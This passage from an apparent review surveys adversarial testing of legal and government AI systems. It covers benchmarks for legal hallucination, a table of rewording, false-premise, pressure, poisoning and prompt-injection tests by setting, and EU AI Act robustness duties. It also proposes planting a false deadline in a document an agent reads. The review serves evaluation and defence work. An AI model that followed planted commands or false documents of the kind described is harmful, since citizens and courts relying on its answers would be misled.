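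*t* ∈ *T*(*r*) and *j* ∈ *J*(*r*),

where *T*(*r*) is the period when the rule is in force and *J*(*r*) is the set of places where it applies. Under this definition, a perfect quotation from a repealed statute would still be an error.

It also suggests that, for high-stakes advice, a system's set of possible answers should contain the right one at least 95% of the time. The system would decline to answer when its confidence was below a threshold, which developers would set using questions that legal experts had already answered. This only works if later questions resemble those. An attacker looks for questions that don't, so a system could meet the 95% target in ordinary use and miss it badly under attack.

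### Benchmarks for public-sector agents

An agent is a system that carries out a series of steps, such as searching a database and filling in a form, with little supervision. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, examined whether existing benchmarks could help an agency decide to use one. They derived six criteria from theories of public administration and automation, then reduced them to five labels for screening:

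- **Process-based:** the tasks depend on one another, as the steps of real work do.
- **Realistic:** the tasks and data resemble those that staff actually handle.
- **Public-sector-specific:** the tasks occur in government or have to meet the same requirements.
- **Cost:** the benchmark reports how much the agent costs to run.
- **Fairness:** it reports whether the agent treats different groups fairly.

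The researchers searched a preprint server and the proceedings of machine-learning conferences for papers on LLM agents and benchmarks. They found about 1,300 (the paper gives both 1,304 and 1,312). They labelled 54 of the papers by hand to refine the instructions for a language model, which then labelled the papers.

No benchmark met all the criteria. Only one reported both cost and fairness, and 77.6% reported neither. Just eight were both process-based and specific to the public sector, covering subjects such as court administration, climate finance and logistics.

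Rystrøm and colleagues argue that labelling errors are unlikely to have hidden a complete benchmark, because the language model generally applied labels more often than they did. This is true of some labels, but the model marked only 15% of the comparison papers as relevant to the public sector, while the researchers marked 24%. There may therefore be more than eight public-sector benchmarks. The main finding, that no benchmark was complete, is less likely to be wrong, because so few papers reported both cost and fairness, and the model agreed well with the researchers on those two labels.

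The review says little about adversarial testing. Rystrøm and colleagues considered including robustness but found that its definitions varied too much. A benchmark could therefore meet all their criteria without containing any misleading questions.

General reviews are even less specific. Kumar and Mishra mention law only as one of several high-stakes fields. *Red teaming large language models* (2025) covers attacks that use prompts, manipulate data, exploit the model, extract information or degrade performance, but its abstract doesn't mention any legal or government setting. These categories can help testers plan attacks, but they don't show which attacks anyone has tried on court or agency systems.

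### New tests of legal hallucination

American lawyers often follow a citation with a short explanation in brackets, such as "(holding that the deadline is 60 days)". In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether models could tell if a decision supports such an explanation. They used 180 explanations from briefs filed with New York's highest court as style examples for a language model, which wrote 849 supported explanations of 85 of the court's decisions.

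The model also altered these to produce about 1,700 explanations that the decision contradicts and about 850 that it neither supports nor contradicts. Some alterations reversed the outcome or attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge. Others added a plausible precedent that the decision never cites, or a missing detail such as the length of a sentence.

Seven models each received the full decision and one explanation at a time. The best model reached 97% accuracy. Across the models, missing support was harder to detect than a contradiction, and invented but plausible precedents lowered performance the most.

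Checking a citation is easier when someone has already supplied the right document, but in *Who Checks the Citations?*, GPT-5 had to find the sources itself. At 97% accuracy, the chance of correctly classifying all the explanations in a brief with 40 of them would be about 30% (0.97⁴⁰), if the errors were independent. Demir and Canbaz also excluded decisions that triggered the language model's safety filters, such as those describing sexual violence or homicide in detail, so the result may not apply to serious criminal appeals.

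*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) had experts record hallucinations separately from reasoning quality. Legal hallucination is therefore less neglected than it was when Hu and colleagues wrote their survey. But each of these studies covers one country's law, so readers can't combine their results into a general hallucination rate.

### Which tests exist for which settings

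The table below sorts the adversarial tests from earlier sections by type of attack and setting, with an example of each combination that researchers have tested. "In deployment" means people attacked a product or service as its users receive it. "Laboratory only" means researchers attacked models on similar tasks outside such a service, even if the public uses the same models elsewhere. The last column covers questions about what the law says that aren't tied to a particular dispute or a citizen's request for help. The poisoning row includes tests in which researchers gave false documents directly to the model.

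| Test | Courts | Legal products | Citizen information | Policy and statutory analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Laboratory only: *J&H* | No published test found | No published test found | Laboratory only: Ioannou and colleagues |
| False premise | Laboratory only: Ho and Martin | In deployment: Magesh and colleagues | Laboratory only: de la Fuente and colleagues | Laboratory only: Szelestey and colleagues, Elmahjub and colleagues |
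| Pressure | Laboratory only: Suttle and Lillis | No published test found | No published test found | Laboratory only: *Resistant to Lawyers* |
| Poisoning | Laboratory only: *J&H* | No published test found | No published test found | Laboratory only: Molfetta and colleagues |
| Injection | Laboratory only: Chen and colleagues | No published test found | In deployment, but not for accuracy: GOV.UK Chat | No published test found |

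The reviews point out missing work on hallucination, privacy, toxicity, cost and fairness, and the lack of a standard measure. Researchers have often attacked models on legal tasks but rarely the finished products that lawyers and citizens use, a gap that none of the reviews mentions. In the table, eight of the 20 combinations have no published test, and seven of those concern legal products or citizen information.

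The table has no figure for how often a current legal product or government chatbot gives a false answer under attack. Of the two "in deployment" entries, the Stanford audit included only a few false-premise questions, which date from 2024, and the attacks on GOV.UK Chat did not measure its accuracy.

Some studies nearly filled an empty cell in the table. Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI some questions again, covering fewer states at a time, but this changed the questions' scope as well as their wording. The election test compared English questions with Spanish ones but did not reword them within either language. *J&H* included a specialist legal model but tested it on a court's task, so the table lists the study under courts.

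Vendors and agencies may have privately run tests that would fill the empty cells, as the AI Security Institute did with GOV.UK Chat. The evidence in the filled cells also varies in strength, from Ho and Martin's single invented holding to the thousands of cases in *J&H*.

Testing how citizen chatbots respond to disagreement would be a sensible place to start. Liu and colleagues report that chatbots at three US agencies, including the tax and social security authorities, have handled more than 70 million interactions. Any user can dispute an answer, so outside testers need no special access for this. Testing how the chatbots respond to a planted document would require the agency's cooperation, because outsiders can't safely add false pages to a live service.

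### Smaller jurisdictions and other languages

In the survey by Hu and colleagues, 43 of the 58 entries in the tables use only English or only Chinese. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) points out that most legal benchmarks come from English-speaking, common-law jurisdictions, where past court decisions are a main source of law. This leaves civil-law jurisdictions such as Taiwan without large tests of their own legal rules. Samson and colleagues found a similar shortage of tests for governments that don't work in English.

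Some claims about missing languages are overstated. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), which draws on six court registries, states that no earlier benchmark covered Ukrainian, Polish, Czech or Lithuanian legal text. But EUR-Lex-Sum, a benchmark listed in Hu and colleagues' tables, contains legislative summaries in all 24 official EU languages, including Polish, Czech and Lithuanian, so the gap for those three is in national court decisions.

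*Multi-Legal-Bench* also warns that a benchmark built from court records can contain its own answers. For example, a test might ask a model to predict the outcome of an appeal but leave that outcome in the document's heading. A high score would then show only that the model can find it. Attacks on the rest of the text might also appear to do little harm, because the heading would still state the outcome.

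Adding languages to a test does not solve the problem if a model does not know the local law. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) compares the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) with Saudi Arabia's data protection law. Three freely accessible models answered 60 questions on each law in both Arabic and English. The questions asked the models to identify the article that governs a matter, verify a true or false premise, or provide an article that does not exist.

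In both languages, the models answered the GDPR citation questions almost perfectly but invented most of their citations for Saudi law. They stated 91% of the invented citations with high confidence. They did worst on questions about repealed articles or the division between the statute and its implementing regulations. The study concludes that the risk depends on the jurisdiction, not the language.

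That conclusion is convincing for article numbers but too broad for legal information in general. In the US election test, the models did worse in Spanish than in English, although the law was the same. A model can identify the rule that applies and still leave out more details in one language than in another.

The language of a question can also lead a model to the wrong country's law. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) shows that models infer the user's jurisdiction partly from language, and can get it wrong even when the answer is fluent and plausible. A Polish speaker living in Ireland who asks about sick pay in Polish might receive the rules for Poland. A tester could look for such errors by asking each question in both languages, with and without naming the country.

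Judging by their published designs, none of these tests is adversarial except for the Saudi study's false premises. They show where ordinary accuracy may be low, but they don't measure robust accuracy in, for example, Polish benefits law.

### Long tasks

*LexAgentHallu* (2026) tested 18 legal agents on multi-step tasks and sorted their hallucinations into seven categories and 27 subclasses, including procedural errors and false statements about law. Early mistakes in reasoning or tool use can lead to invented holdings and wrong citations later. The study also found that an agent can reach the right answer for the wrong reason, which a test of the final answer alone would miss.

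*LexAgentHallu* claims that existing legal benchmarks test only single questions and final outcomes. This overlooks LegalAgentBench, which appears in Hu and colleagues' tables. That benchmark has 300 tasks involving 37 tools and measures progress as well as success. The paper's contribution is a more detailed account of where and how legal agents hallucinate.

Even rare errors can accumulate over a long task. Some agents will notice and correct an early mistake, while others will build on it.

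A long task also gives an attacker more opportunities, because every page or file the agent opens could contain a false statement or a hidden command. None of the studies in the table attacks an agent partway through such a task. Researchers could test this by having an agent prepare a benefits appeal and planting a false deadline in one of the first documents it reads. They would record whether the agent checks the deadline, whether later documents lead it to correct the error, and whether the finished appeal is wrong.

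### Results for outdated models

Einarsson and colleagues observe that evidence on any specific model "dates fast". In 2026, both *Trustworthy Legal Reasoning* and the Japanese bar exam study still cited the Stanford audit's hallucination rates for legal research tools, without mentioning in those passages that the tests were run in spring 2024.

The most informative tests are often the slowest. When a new model is released, agencies may get multiple-choice results quickly but wait months for lawyers to grade the kind of answer a court or law firm would use.

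Old accuracy figures probably underestimate what newer models can do, as *AusClinBench* suggests, but changes in attack results are harder to predict. Developers can train a new model to resist published attacks, but an attacker can write new ones. A current model that resists an attack from 2024 may still fail against one designed for it.

A test stays more useful if others can rerun it. Its creators can publish the software, the scoring rules and the date of the law behind each reference answer, while keeping some questions private so that developers can't train on them. An agency can then rerun the test whenever its supplier changes the model or its instructions. When testing against attacks, the agency should also pay someone to look for new weaknesses instead of only repeating old attacks.

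### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires systems the Act classifies as high-risk to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must declare in the instructions for use the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people.

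Article 15 also requires systems to resist outsiders who try to change their output by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. But the article doesn't specify a test, a minimum number of questions or a pass mark. It leaves the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

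The duties seem broad enough to cover all five types of test in the table. Rewording, false premises and disagreement could count as errors that arise from interaction with people. Hidden commands fit the reference to inputs designed to cause a mistake. A false page in a search collection fits less clearly, because the article's clause on data poisoning refers to training data, but the general duty to resist outside manipulation should still apply.

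Technical standards could make these duties more specific. In October 2026 the Commission announced that it had published the reference to EN 18286:2026, a harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Such a standard mainly covers how a provider organises its work. A month later, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness in how the standards organisations develop AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Openness matters because whoever writes a testing standard helps decide which failures providers look for.

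The advice Brazil's Conselho Nacional de Justiça gave courts is more specific than Article 15, because it lists attacks to try. But it covers only one type of threat and doesn't set a maximum success rate.

### Which uses the EU duties cover

The Act's list of high-risk uses, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, includes systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case. This category would not normally cover a research tool intended only for lawyers in private practice. According to the European Commission's examples, a system that drafts judgments is high-risk, as is one that analyses a case's facts to select relevant precedents for a judge. A keyword search engine for cases is not high-risk, and neither is a chatbot on a court's website that tells visitors about deadlines and remedies.

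For public benefits, the European Commission treats a system as high-risk if it recommends whether someone should receive unemployment benefit. The same applies to a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about an individual application, because the answer can influence the decision. A system that matches people with suitable services and fills in application forms is not high-risk if it does not assess eligibility.

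These distinctions leave out some harmful errors. The Commission doesn't consider a court's website chatbot high-risk, even though it could cause someone to miss an appeal by giving the wrong deadline. A benefits chatbot that only explains general rules to the public probably wouldn't count as high-risk either, though the same mistake could matter legally if the chatbot gave a case handler the wrong information. Agencies would test these chatbots for such errors only if they chose to or another rule required it.

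The boundaries may still change. The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) for comment in May and says it will revise them before adopting a final version.

The duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for uses on the Act's separate list, including those in courts and public benefits, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the new date as 2 August 2028. Article 15 therefore will not require a provider of judgment-drafting software to show any particular level of robustness until December 2027, and even then the article will not specify which attacks to try.
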